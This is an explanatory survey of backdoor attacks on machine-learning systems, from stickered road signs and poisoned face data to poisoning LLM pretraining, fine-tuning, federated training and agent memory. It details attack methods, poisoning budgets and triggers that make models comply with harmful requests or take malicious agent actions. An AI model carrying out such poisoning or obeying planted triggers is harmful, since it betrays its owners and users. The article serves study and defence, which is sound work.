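# Backdoor attacks on machine-learning systems: triggers planted in training and triggers planted at inference

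## What is a backdoor in a machine-learning system?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning system, a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written instructions. When a particular feature appears in the input, the system behaves in a way an attacker chose in advance. Without that feature, it works as its owner expects. Owners usually test a system on ordinary inputs, which do not contain the feature, so a system with a backdoor can pass the test. Many researchers call a backdoor a trojan.

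The standard example is a road-sign classifier of the kind a self-driving car would need. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built one that sorts photographs of American signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Its average accuracy on unaltered photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a classifier they trained without the backdoor. When they added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to images of stop signs, the classifier labelled 90.3% of them as speed limits. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the classifier labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. One photograph is weak evidence of what would happen on a road, but it shows that the sticker need not match the training images pixel for pixel.

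The yellow square is the trigger, and the wrong label is the payload, the behaviour that the trigger causes. A trigger rule, here "yellow square, therefore speed limit", links the two, and some part of the system has to store it. In this classifier the rule was stored in the weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, because Gu and colleagues had added stickered, mislabelled photographs to the training set.

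A trigger can also be a phrase, a topic or the length of the input, and a payload can be an action as well as a label. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) applies the 2017 definition almost unchanged to agents. These are programs in which a language model browses the web, edits files and executes commands.

### The attacker's two objectives

Write $F$ for the attacked system and $F_0$ for the same system without the attack. Let $x$ be an ordinary input from the distribution $\pi$ of inputs that users send, $t$ the trigger, $x \oplus t$ the input with the trigger added, and $y^*$ the output that the attacker wants. The attacker tries to make both of these probabilities high:

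$$\Pr_{x\sim\pi}\left[F(x\oplus t)=y^*\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\pi}\left[F(x)=F_0(x)\right]$$

A backdoor attack must make both probabilities high in the same system. Achieving either alone is trivial, because a system that always outputs $y^*$ makes the left-hand probability 1, and an unmodified system makes the right-hand probability 1.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) state nearly the same pair for agents in *AgentPoison*. Their $y^*$ is a malicious action, such as a sudden stop by a self-driving car or the deletion of a patient's records. On clean requests, they want the agent to take the appropriate benign action.

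Gu and colleagues set a weaker requirement for clean inputs. In their setting, a user sends a training job to an outside firm, tests the returned model on validation data that the firm has never seen, and accepts it if its accuracy reaches some threshold $a^*$. The attacker only has to meet that threshold, so individual clean outputs may change. In the road-sign classifier, a user who checked only the average accuracy would have seen a drop of 0.7 points, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% and accuracy on warning signs rose from 91.0% to 93.3%.

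### How researchers measure a backdoor

The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's target, estimates the left-hand probability. *BITE* (2022), a paper on backdoors in text classifiers, counts only inputs whose true label differs from the target. Classifiers need this restriction because if half of the test sentences already had the target label, an accurate classifier without a backdoor would have an attack success rate of about 50%.

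Clean accuracy is the system's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and it serves as a proxy for the right-hand probability. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set, or of the texts the system searches, that the attacker supplied. It measures the attacker's effort and, to some extent, the risk of discovery, since fewer planted items are harder to find.

A high attack success rate is weak evidence of a backdoor by itself, because the trigger may also change the output of a system that nobody attacked. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested this by training each text classifier twice, once on clean data and once on poisoned data, and running both versions on the same triggered test set. One of the attacks uses a writing style as its trigger, so the attacker rewrites a sentence as poetry, for example, or in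 the style of the Bible. On a dataset of hate speech, the poisoned version of BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, gave the attacker's label to 90.04% of the sentences rewritten as poetry. The clean version gave that label to 88.55% of the same sentences, a difference of only 1.49 percentage points.

Shen and colleagues therefore propose to report the difference,

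$$\text{ASRD}=\left|\,\text{ASR}(f_p,T_p)-\text{ASR}(f_c,T_p)\,\right|,$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, $f_p$ the poisoned model, $f_c$ the clean one and $T_p$ the triggered test set. For the poetry trigger it comes to 1.5 points. They also tried a cruder attack that inserts a fixed piece of text. On a dataset of film reviews, the success rate was 8.92% for the clean model and 100% for the poisoned one, a difference of 91 points. So the conspicuous trigger was a real backdoor, and the elegant one, on the hate-speech data, mostly was not.

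Shen and colleagues found two reasons why a clean model so often gives the attacker's label. Rewriting can take a sentence so far from the training data that a model misclassifies it even without a backdoor. By their measure, 21.1% of the film-review sentences rewritten as poetry were that far from the training data. Rewriting can also change a sentence's meaning so that the attacker's label is correct.

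If the clean model already gives the target on 88.55% of inputs, poisoning can raise this measure by at most 11.45 points, so a small increase doesn't prove that training failed to plant a rule. Poisoning had a clear effect when the same poetry trigger was used on film reviews, where the rate rose from 79.45% to 93.35%.

The road-sign example passes this check. When Gu and colleagues tested their honest classifier on signs with the yellow square, its average accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the sticker does some harm even without a backdoor. But the honest classifier still identified 81.3% of the stickered stop signs correctly, so it misclassified at most 18.7% of them as speed-limit signs, compared with 90.3% for the backdoored classifier.

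A reported success rate should also specify which stage of the attack it measures. When the trigger rule is in a store of texts, the attack succeeds only if the planted text gets into the store, a search returns it, and the model acts on it. *MemPoison* (2026), a paper on planting backdoors in the memory of agents, reports a separate rate for each of these steps. The rates can differ widely. Chen and colleagues report 82% for retrieval and 63% for the whole attack, with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. In their abstract, they give an "attack success rate" above 80%, which is consistent with the retrieval rate but could be mistaken for the share of requests that end in a malicious action.

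### Where a system takes in outside material

An attacker gets the trigger rule into the system through material that the system takes in but its owner did not write.

Training is the oldest of them. A training algorithm takes examples $x_i$ with their correct answers $z_i$ and searches for the weights $\theta$ that make the total error small:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),z_i\big)$$

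Here $f_\theta$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. Every example in the sum influences the weights, including any that an attacker wrote. Developers of large language models scrape much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples, to fit it for a particular job. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* that the user often relies on strangers for both the new examples and the pretrained model. A user can also hand the whole training job to an outside firm, as in the road-sign case. The firm can then change the training procedure or the weights as it likes.

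Language models can also pick up a task without any training or change to their weights. If a prompt contains a few worked examples, the model tends to continue the pattern set by whoever wrote them. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effect lasts only as long as the examples remain in the prompt.

In many applications no person picks that extra material. A search does, and most such searches rely on embeddings. An encoder $E$ turns each text into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system can then score a stored text $k$ against a user's query $q$ by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings,

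$$\text{sim}(q,k)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(k)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(k)\rVert},$$

and return the few texts that score highest. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, puts those texts into the prompt together with the query. Developers like it because they can update what the system knows by editing a collection of documents, with no retraining. An attacker who can edit the collection gets the same convenience. The embeddings themselves bring in nothing from outside, but they determine which stored texts reach the model, so a planted text is useless to the attacker unless it scores well on the right queries.

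Agent memory is a store that an agent writes to during its work and reads in later sessions. The agents that Chen and colleagues describe keep past requests paired with their solutions. For a new request, the system retrieves the closest pairs by embedding and gives them to the model as worked examples. This step combines all three mechanisms (embeddings, retrieval and in-context learning). Unlike an ordinary document collection, memory is written by the agent, which records its own interactions, and people who merely talk to the agent may influence what it records.

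All of this material reaches a language model in the same form as its developer's instructions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

### Attacks that resemble backdoors

Data poisoning means altering the data that a system learns from or retrieves, and much of it involves no trigger. Some attackers only want to make a model worse. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a spam filter. The attacker sends spam full of words from legitimate emails, the filter learns to associate those words with spam, and it starts to block legitimate emails. Unlike a backdoor attack, this kind of attack harms performance on clean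 inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals it.

Other poisoning attacks target one fixed input. Goldblum and colleagues cite an attack on speech recognition that makes the system misrecognize one particular digit when one particular person says it. As with a backdoor, accuracy on clean inputs hardly drops. But the attacker must choose the target before training and cannot transfer the effect to a new input, whereas the yellow square works on stop signs the attacker has never seen.

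An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model trained without tampering gets it wrong. For example, researchers have designed stickers that make such a model misread stop signs. They had to search for a pattern that the model happened to mishandle, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the pattern and can choose an inconspicuous one. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in non-malicious models. They expect backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples are eliminated, because neural networks are meant to treat inputs with certain properties in a special way. Nine years later, there is still no complete fix for adversarial examples, so nobody has been able to test that prediction.

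A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round the restrictions on a model's output, for example by asking a chatbot to play a character who has no rules. It exploits an existing weakness, so nobody has to plant one. A backdoor can also act as a jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoned training data that turns a single word or phrase into a jailbreak for any request. The backdoor's payload is then the lifting of those restrictions.

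Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model takes as an instruction. In a typical case, an email assistant reads an email containing a hidden order to forward the user's messages to a stranger, and carries it out. The order takes effect as soon as the model reads it. If the text instead lies in the assistant's memory and calls for forwarding only when a certain client's name comes up, it has a trigger and a payload, and it satisfies both formulas above. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds a large overlap between prompt injection and backdoors that attackers plant in prompts or retrieved texts.

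### What "inference-time" refers to

Inference means running a finished model on an input, and every trigger fires at that stage. The stickered stop sign and a poisoned memory entry both do their damage then. Defining an "inference-time backdoor" as one that acts at inference would therefore include every backdoor.

Usage in the literature is inconsistent. Goldblum and colleagues class backdoors as attacks on both training and testing. Vassilev and colleagues confine the term "poisoning attack" to the training stage, yet they list "knowledge base poisoning" among the techniques of prompt injection against running systems. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) uses "poisoning" both for attacks on memory and retrieval stores at inference time and for attacks on the model during training.

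The useful distinction concerns where the trigger rule is stored, and hence when it got there. A system built on a language model computes something like

$$F(x)=f_\theta\big(x,\,C(x)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $C(x)$ for everything else that the system supplies with the input: example prompts, retrieved documents, memory entries, and the output of any code that assembles the prompt. In a training-time backdoor the rule lies in $\theta$, and training put it there. In an inference-time backdoor $\theta$ may be perfectly clean, and the rule lies in the material or code behind $C$, which the system reads or runs afresh at each use. A planted memory entry may wait for months before a request contains its trigger, and the backdoor is still an inference-time one. Someone who sees only the outputs of $F$ cannot tell the two apart.

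## How does training make a model obey a trigger?

An attacker plants a trigger rule in the model's weights by adding training examples, like the mislabelled stop signs in the road-sign case. The model can fit these examples best by responding to the trigger.

### Two attacks from 2017

Before turning to road signs, Gu and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The worst of the 90 gave the attacker's label on all but 0.09% of triggered images, and the error rate on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. They report that the attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training set.

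Ten per cent is a lot of poisoned data, but the attacker in this scenario runs the training and can add as much as needed. Some of the digit attacks also required changing the training settings to bring the error down, which someone who only supplies data could not do.

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker with much less access, who can add a few images to a face-recognition system's training set but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. The system had to distinguish 1,283 people, using about 600,000 video frames. Chen and colleagues pasted the same purple sunglasses onto 57 pictures of faces and labelled them all as one target person. The trained system then identified around 90% of the test faces wearing those sunglasses as the target. Its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5%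 and 98.0%, against 97.83% for a clean model. Other glasses did not trigger the backdoor.

The poisoning rate here is about 0.01%, a thousandth of the rate in the digit experiment. That figure makes the attack look slightly more efficient than it was. An average person in the dataset had about 470 images, so 57 additions would make up roughly one in nine of the images labeled with the target's name. Training also drew the same number of images per person in each pass, so the size of the whole dataset did little to dilute the poison.

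The researchers also photographed five friends wearing real sunglasses and real reading glasses, at five angles each. Digitally edited poisoned images were not enough to make the attack work on these photographs, so the researchers added real photographs to the poisoned images, always testing on a person whose photographs they had left out. With the sunglasses, the attack reached a 100% success rate for two of the five people after 40 poisoned images, but was still below that for the other three after 200. Each rate is based on five photographs, which is enough to show that the attack can work in front of a camera but too few to estimate reliably how often it does.

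### A worked example

A linear classifier is simple enough to follow the poison through the arithmetic. Suppose it decides whether a sign is a speed limit. It has ordinary features $x_1,\dots,x_d$ (colours, shapes and so on) and one trigger feature $t$, which is 1 if the yellow square is present and 0 otherwise. It adds up a score and turns the score into a probability:

$$s=b+\sum_j w_jx_j+v\,t,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

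Training starts with $v=0$ and goes through the examples. Let $z$ be 1 if an example's label is "speed limit" and 0 if it is not, and let $\eta$ be the step size. With the usual loss for this kind of classifier, one step on one example changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_j=\eta\,(z-p)\,x_j,\qquad \Delta v=\eta\,(z-p)\,t.$$

In clean data $t$ is always 0, so clean examples never change $v$, whatever their labels. Poisoned examples have $t=1$ and $z=1$, so each one raises $v$ by $\eta(1-p)$.

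Suppose the classifier scores a stop sign at $-3$, giving a probability of about 5% that it is a speed limit sign. With a yellow square sticker and the wrong label, the sign starts from the same score, so the error $1-p$ is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. The trigger weight $v$ therefore rises quickly at first and then more slowly. When $v$ reaches 6, the sign with the sticker scores $+3$, a probability of about 95%. Without the sticker, the sign still scores $-3$ because $v$ is multiplied by zero.

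In practice, training usually also penalises large weights. If the penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}v^2$, added to the average loss, then $v$ settles where the push from the poisoned examples balances it:

$$\rho\,(1-p)=\lambda v,$$

where $\rho$ is the poisoning rate. Suppose $\lambda$ is such that $v$ settles at 6 when one example in 100 is poisoned. With one in 1,000, solving the same equation gives $v\approx3.8$, and the stickered stop sign gets a probability of about 70%, which still counts as a speed limit. With one in 10,000, $v\approx1.1$ and the probability is 13%, so the attack fails. (These figures hold the other weights fixed and assume that every poisoned sign starts from $-3$.) An attacker can therefore cut the poison a good deal before the attack stops working, but not indefinitely.

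An attacker can get round this limit by making the trigger feature in the poisoned example very large. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can then be enough, with high probability. The attacker needs to know the size of the training set, the training settings and a bound on the size of the inputs, but none of the actual data. The example required by the paper's theorem for linear classifiers gets larger as the training set grows, so it may stand out from the rest of the data, although much smaller examples were enough in the experiments. The paper does not study whether a filter would catch the poisoned example.

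### What the linear model leaves out

Poisoned examples also move weights other than the trigger weight. A poisoned stop sign is still red and octagonal, so its wrong label pulls the weights for red and octagonal towards "speed limit". This pull is small if there are few poisoned examples, and it fades as $v$ grows, because $1-p$ shrinks for all the weights together.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, worked out the consequences for a linear model with about as many features as training examples. Strengthening the trigger in the training data makes the poisoned examples easier to fit, so they disturb the other weights less and clean accuracy rises. But the success rate of a test trigger of fixed strength rises only up to a point and then falls, because the model needs less weight on a stronger training trigger. In the worked example, if the sticker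 counts as $t=2$ in training, a weight of 3 is enough to bring the poisoned sign to $+3$. A real sticker with $t=1$ then lifts a stop sign only from $-3$ to 0, where the model is equally likely to choose either class. Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in ResNet-18, a deep image network, trained to separate two classes of photographs with 5% of the data poisoned.

The example also assumes that the trigger never occurs in clean data. That is true of the dark corner of the digit images, but some people in a face dataset do wear sunglasses, and their correctly labelled pictures push the trigger weight back down. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) shows more generally that, for clean data that follow a normal distribution, the best direction for a trigger is the one in which the data vary least, and that an arbitrarily small trigger can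 succeed if the data do not vary at all in some direction. Peinemann and colleagues prove that a linear model poisoned in such a direction gives exactly the same outputs on clean data as an unpoisoned one.

No input to a deep network directly indicates a yellow square, so its early layers have to compute that feature. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that only detected the trigger. They found none in the first layer of the road-sign networks, where the sticker appears at many sizes and angles. But in the last convolutional layer, just before the part that classifies the sign, three groups of neurons became active only when the sticker was in view.

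Deep networks can also learn trigger rules that no linear classifier could. In one experiment, the trigger was meant to make a network label every digit as the next one up, with 9 labeled as some lower digit. In a linear classifier, a trigger adds a fixed bonus to each digit's score. To turn 0 into 1, the bonus for 1 must be larger than the bonus for 0. The bonus for 2 must be larger still, and so on up to 9. Since 9 then has the largest bonus, the trigger can't also turn a 9 into a lower digit. The deep network learned the rule and failed to follow it on only 0.56% of triggered images.

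### Wrong labels and correct ones

All these attacks use wrong labels, so researchers call them dirty-label attacks. Anyone who looks at a poisoned example can see that its label is wrong. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed that inspecting a few hundred images can be enough to expose some of the poisoned ones. They hid 100 mislabelled images among the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then used a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted images to rank the rest by how badly their labels fitted. About 20 of the 100 were among the worst 300.

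An attacker can keep every label correct by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. This is called a clean-label attack, and in its simple form it hardly works. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of the target class, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The attack is weak because the model can classify these images correctly without the trigger, so training changes the trigger weight very little. In the linear classifier, a photograph of a bird that already scores $+3$ for "bird" has an error of 0.05, so it changes the trigger weight about a twentieth as much as a mislabelled image that scores $-3$.

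They solved this by making the bird hard for the model to recognise. They altered each image slightly, so that it misled another classifier but still looked like a bird to people, and then added the trigger. With 75 such images, 0.15% of the training set, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the classes. During training, the model kept failing on the poisoned images whenever the researchers removed the trigger, which confirms that it was relying on the trigger and not on the bird.

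Keeping the labels correct makes the attack harder, though. Turner and colleagues' attacker needs a second trained classifier and data similar to the victim's, and 75 mislabelled images work better than 75 correctly labelled ones. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned data and succeed less often. *Narcissus* (2022), however, reports a clean-label attack that poisons 0.05% of the training set and requires only examples of the target class. Some clean-label attacks also keep the trigger out of the training set. Goldblum and colleagues describe one in which the attacker alters correctly labelled images until the network's internal representation of them resembles that of triggered images, so a person who inspects the data sees neither a wrong label nor a trigger.

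Many developers randomly flip and crop their training images to add variety, which can also defeat a badly designed trigger. In Turner and colleagues' tests, this made a trigger in one corner of the image almost useless. When they put the pattern in all four corners, flipping and cropping made the attack stronger, perhaps because the images themselves became harder to learn.

### Kinds of trigger

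Research on vision backdoors has since expanded beyond stickers. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks that make a detector miss objects, or that relabel only the pixels of one object in a scene. The triggers it describes differ mainly in what the attacker gives up to avoid discovery.

A fixed patch is easy for a model to learn and easy for a person to apply, since anyone can print a sticker. But it looks the same every time, and many detectors work by finding that repetition. Physical patches are also sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

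A blended trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Chen and colleagues mixed a pattern $k$ into an image $x$ with a ratio $\alpha$, giving $\alpha k+(1-\alpha)x$. When the pattern was random noise and $\alpha$ was 0.2, a person could hardly see it. They poisoned the face-recognition data with 115 such images. At test time, the pattern succeeded on 1.8% of faces when it was faint ($\alpha=0.1$) and on 97.4% when it was strong ($\alpha=0.5$). So an attacker can keep the trigger faint in the training data, where people may look, and make it stronger at test time. However, the attacker can't use this trigger in front of a camera, because nobody can wear a pattern that covers the whole picture.

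A model can also fail to learn a trigger because it is too faint. When Chen and colleagues blended glasses into training images at 20% opacity, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with 57 images of purple sunglasses, but only 7.25% of the time with 57 images of large black-framed reading glasses. They suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face. With 577 images, the success rate was above 90% for every pair they tried.

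Other triggers are meaningful parts of the scene. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) calls these semantic backdoors and notes that they work on unmodified images. In *XMAM* (2022), the attacker labels green cars as birds, and any photograph of a green car can then trigger the backdoor. A more recent attack, in *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), uses an image-editing model to add black sunglasses to people in photographs, so the poisoned images look natural. Semantic triggers give the attacker less control, because an ordinary user may set off the backdoor by accident with a photograph of a green car. Correctly labelled green cars in the clean data also counteract the backdoor.

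Finally, the trigger can be different for every image. In the input-aware attack described by Abbasi and colleagues, a second network generates a pattern for each image, and training ensures that one image's pattern does not work on another. This defeats detectors that search for a single shared pattern, but the attacker has to run the generator on every input, which is hard to do with a physical object such as a stop sign. Abbasi and colleagues class this as injection at inference because the attacker computes the trigger then. But the rule that responds to the trigger is in the model's weights, so the attack is a training-time backdoor by the definition used here.

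Techniques that hide a trigger, such as blending and per-image patterns, often make it less likely to survive heavy image processing or being photographed, according to Abbasi and colleagues. An invisible trigger with a high success rate on digital test images may therefore fail in the physical world.

### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who can edit the weights directly does not need poisoned data. In the linear classifier, the attacker could set $v$ to 6. In a deep network, the attacker first has to find which weights matter, as Gu and colleagues had already done by locating the neurons that respond to the sticker.

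Gu and colleagues used the trigger neurons to strengthen a backdoor that retraining had weakened. In their scenario, a user downloads the backdoored American road-sign network and retrains its final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs, which come in five classes instead of three. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the sticker. A network retrained in the same way from an original without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the backdoor had barely survived. Gu and colleagues then returned to the American network, multiplied the weights leading into the trigger neurons by 20, and repeated the retraining. Accuracy on stickered signs fell to 45.1%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, which a careful user might notice. After retraining, the sticker only caused errors, and the attacker no longer chose which ones.

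Later attacks need fewer changes. Abbasi and colleagues describe work from 2025 in which changing a single bit of a model's stored weights was enough to implant a backdoor. Such an attack leaves no trace in the training data, but it requires access to the weights, which a person who only uploads a few photographs to the web does not have.

### How a backdoor reaches its victim

An attacker's options depend on which part of the process they control. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) distinguish six routes in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*.

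| Route | What the attacker must control | What the attacker can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Collected data | Some training examples and, for a dirty-label attack, their labels | The model, the training run and the rest of the data |
| Outsourced training | The training run, including its settings and the final weights | The customer's private test data |
| Shared pretrained model | The weights that the victim downloads | The data and method of the victim's fine-tuning |
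| Collaborative training | One or a few participants | The server and the other participants |
| Altered code | A software library that the victim uses for training | Any view of the data or the model |
| Changes after deployment | The memory that holds the model's weights | The training data and the training run |

Poisoning collected data requires the least of the attacker, and it matters most for language models because their training text is scraped. The middle column lists the minimum an attacker needs, but more knowledge helps. For example, Turner and colleagues' attack was weaker when the attacker knew the victim's data and architecture only approximately.

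A backdoor in a pretrained model can spread to many models built on it. This is a particular concern for image encoders, which turn pictures into features for other models to use. Abbasi and colleagues report that classifiers built on a backdoored encoder inherit the backdoor even when their builders use only clean data.

Collaborative training, usually in the form of federated learning, lets many devices train one model without sharing their data. Gao and colleagues give the example of Google's word prediction, which learns from text on users' phones. In each round, a server sends the current weights $G$ to $m$ participants, each participant $i$ trains on its own data and returns a change $u_i$, and the server averages the changes:

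$$G_{\text{new}}=G+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m u_i$$

Averaging gives each participant's change a weight of $1/m$, but a participant that has trained a backdoored model can cancel this dilution by multiplying its change by about $m$ before sending it. If the honest changes are small by then, the new shared model is close to the attacker's. *XMAM* describes how this technique, called model replacement, can take over the shared model in a single round. A server could refuse unusually large changes, but a group of malicious participants can also plant the backdoor over several rounds without enlarging their changes. The server cannot check their training data, because the arrangement is meant to keep that data private.

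An attacker who alters training code needs the least inside knowledge and could affect the most people, since many developers build on the same few libraries. Any model trained with an altered library may contain the backdoor, even if the data is clean and the developer is honest.

Inspecting a finished model before deployment can't catch changes made afterwards. In an attack described by Gao and colleagues, the attacker runs a program on the same server as the victim's model. The program accesses its own memory in a pattern that causes electrical disturbances, which flip bits in the neighbouring memory that holds the model's weights. The file on disk is still clean, so the owner would have to check the copy in memory to notice the change.

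## How much poisoned data does a backdoor in a language model need, and does it last?

Developers train a language model in several stages, and an attacker can try to poison any of them. In pretraining, which comes first and uses the most data, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in billions of tokens of text. Instruction tuning then fine-tunes it on requests paired with good answers. In preference training, it learns which of two answers people prefer. Developers who build agents often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success.

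A trigger rule planted in pretraining has to survive all of these later stages to affect the finished product. How much poisoned data it takes to plant a rule is therefore a separate question from whether the rule survives, and the evidence on the amount is much clearer.

### Number of documents or share of the data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of pretraining data that an attacker controls matters. Researchers had assumed that this percentage is fixed. Because larger models train on more text, the attacker would then have to poison more documents, so the attack looked less practical as models grew.

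The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (another name for weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times.

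A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this behavior because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions.

They measured success by perplexity, which indicates how hard a text is to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$ it is

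$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

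The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training text for the 600-million and the 13-billion model, that is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\times10^9}=0.0035\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{420{,}000}{260\times10^9}=0.00016\%.$$

Poisoning 250 documents was enough to backdoor both the smaller and the larger model. If the attack depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smaller model would need about 5,400 for the larger one.

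This may be because clean examples without the trigger do little to contradict the rule, as in the linear classifier, and ordinary web text does not contain the trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned examples by clean data.

General damage to a model, unlike a backdoor, appears to depend on the share of the training data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, $C\varepsilon^a$. They used larger fractions than backdoor researchers do and did not test any trigger, so their result doesn't conflict with the finding of Souly and colleagues. It suggests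 that an attacker who wants to degrade a model in general has to poison more data as the dataset grows.

Souly and colleagues checked their result on Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from the middle of training. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a new payload, a switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. It made no difference whether the poisoning started a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or near the end. Packing many poisoned examples into a single training step made them less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the rule.

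### Poisoning instruction tuning and preference training

The count also mattered more than the percentage in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate. They fitted a curve to the results, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned examples:

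$$\text{ASR}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. If the required percentage were constant, the larger dataset would need about 3,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so the curve summarizes their experiments but is a poor guide to datasets far outside that range.

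The number of poisoned examples needed doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, but it does depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When researchers planted the German payload in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, they needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples for 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. At 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the requirement from 20 poisoned examples to 90.

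Preference training seems harder to poison. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the attack success rate reached 30% for Pythia-2.8B and 7% for Qwen2.5-7B, even though both models had learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of the poisoned training pairs.

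The paper's tentative explanation is that DPO rewards only a preference for one answer over another. Suppose the attacker's answer stays at a probability of one in a million while the normal answer falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion. The model then prefers the attacker's answer to the normal one, but will almost never give either, because it has many other answers to choose from.

### Can 250 documents corrupt any model?

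The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters, well short of the largest models in use, so their pretraining result does not show that 250 documents can corrupt any language model, though it is often summarised that way. The number of poisoned documents required stayed flat while the training data grew more than twentyfold. This makes it plausible that the pattern continues in larger models, but nobody has shown that it does.

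The payload was also nearly harmless, since a chatbot that produces gibberish after a strange phrase is a nuisance that users notice at once. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex payloads, such as malicious actions by an agent, need more poisoned data.

The researchers did not put their 13-billion-parameter models through the later training that a commercial model receives. They did simulate safety training on the models with the German payload, by teaching them to answer in English even when the question was in German. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. This test favours the defender, because the training targeted the behaviour that the attacker had planted, and a developer who doesn't know the payload can't target it as well.

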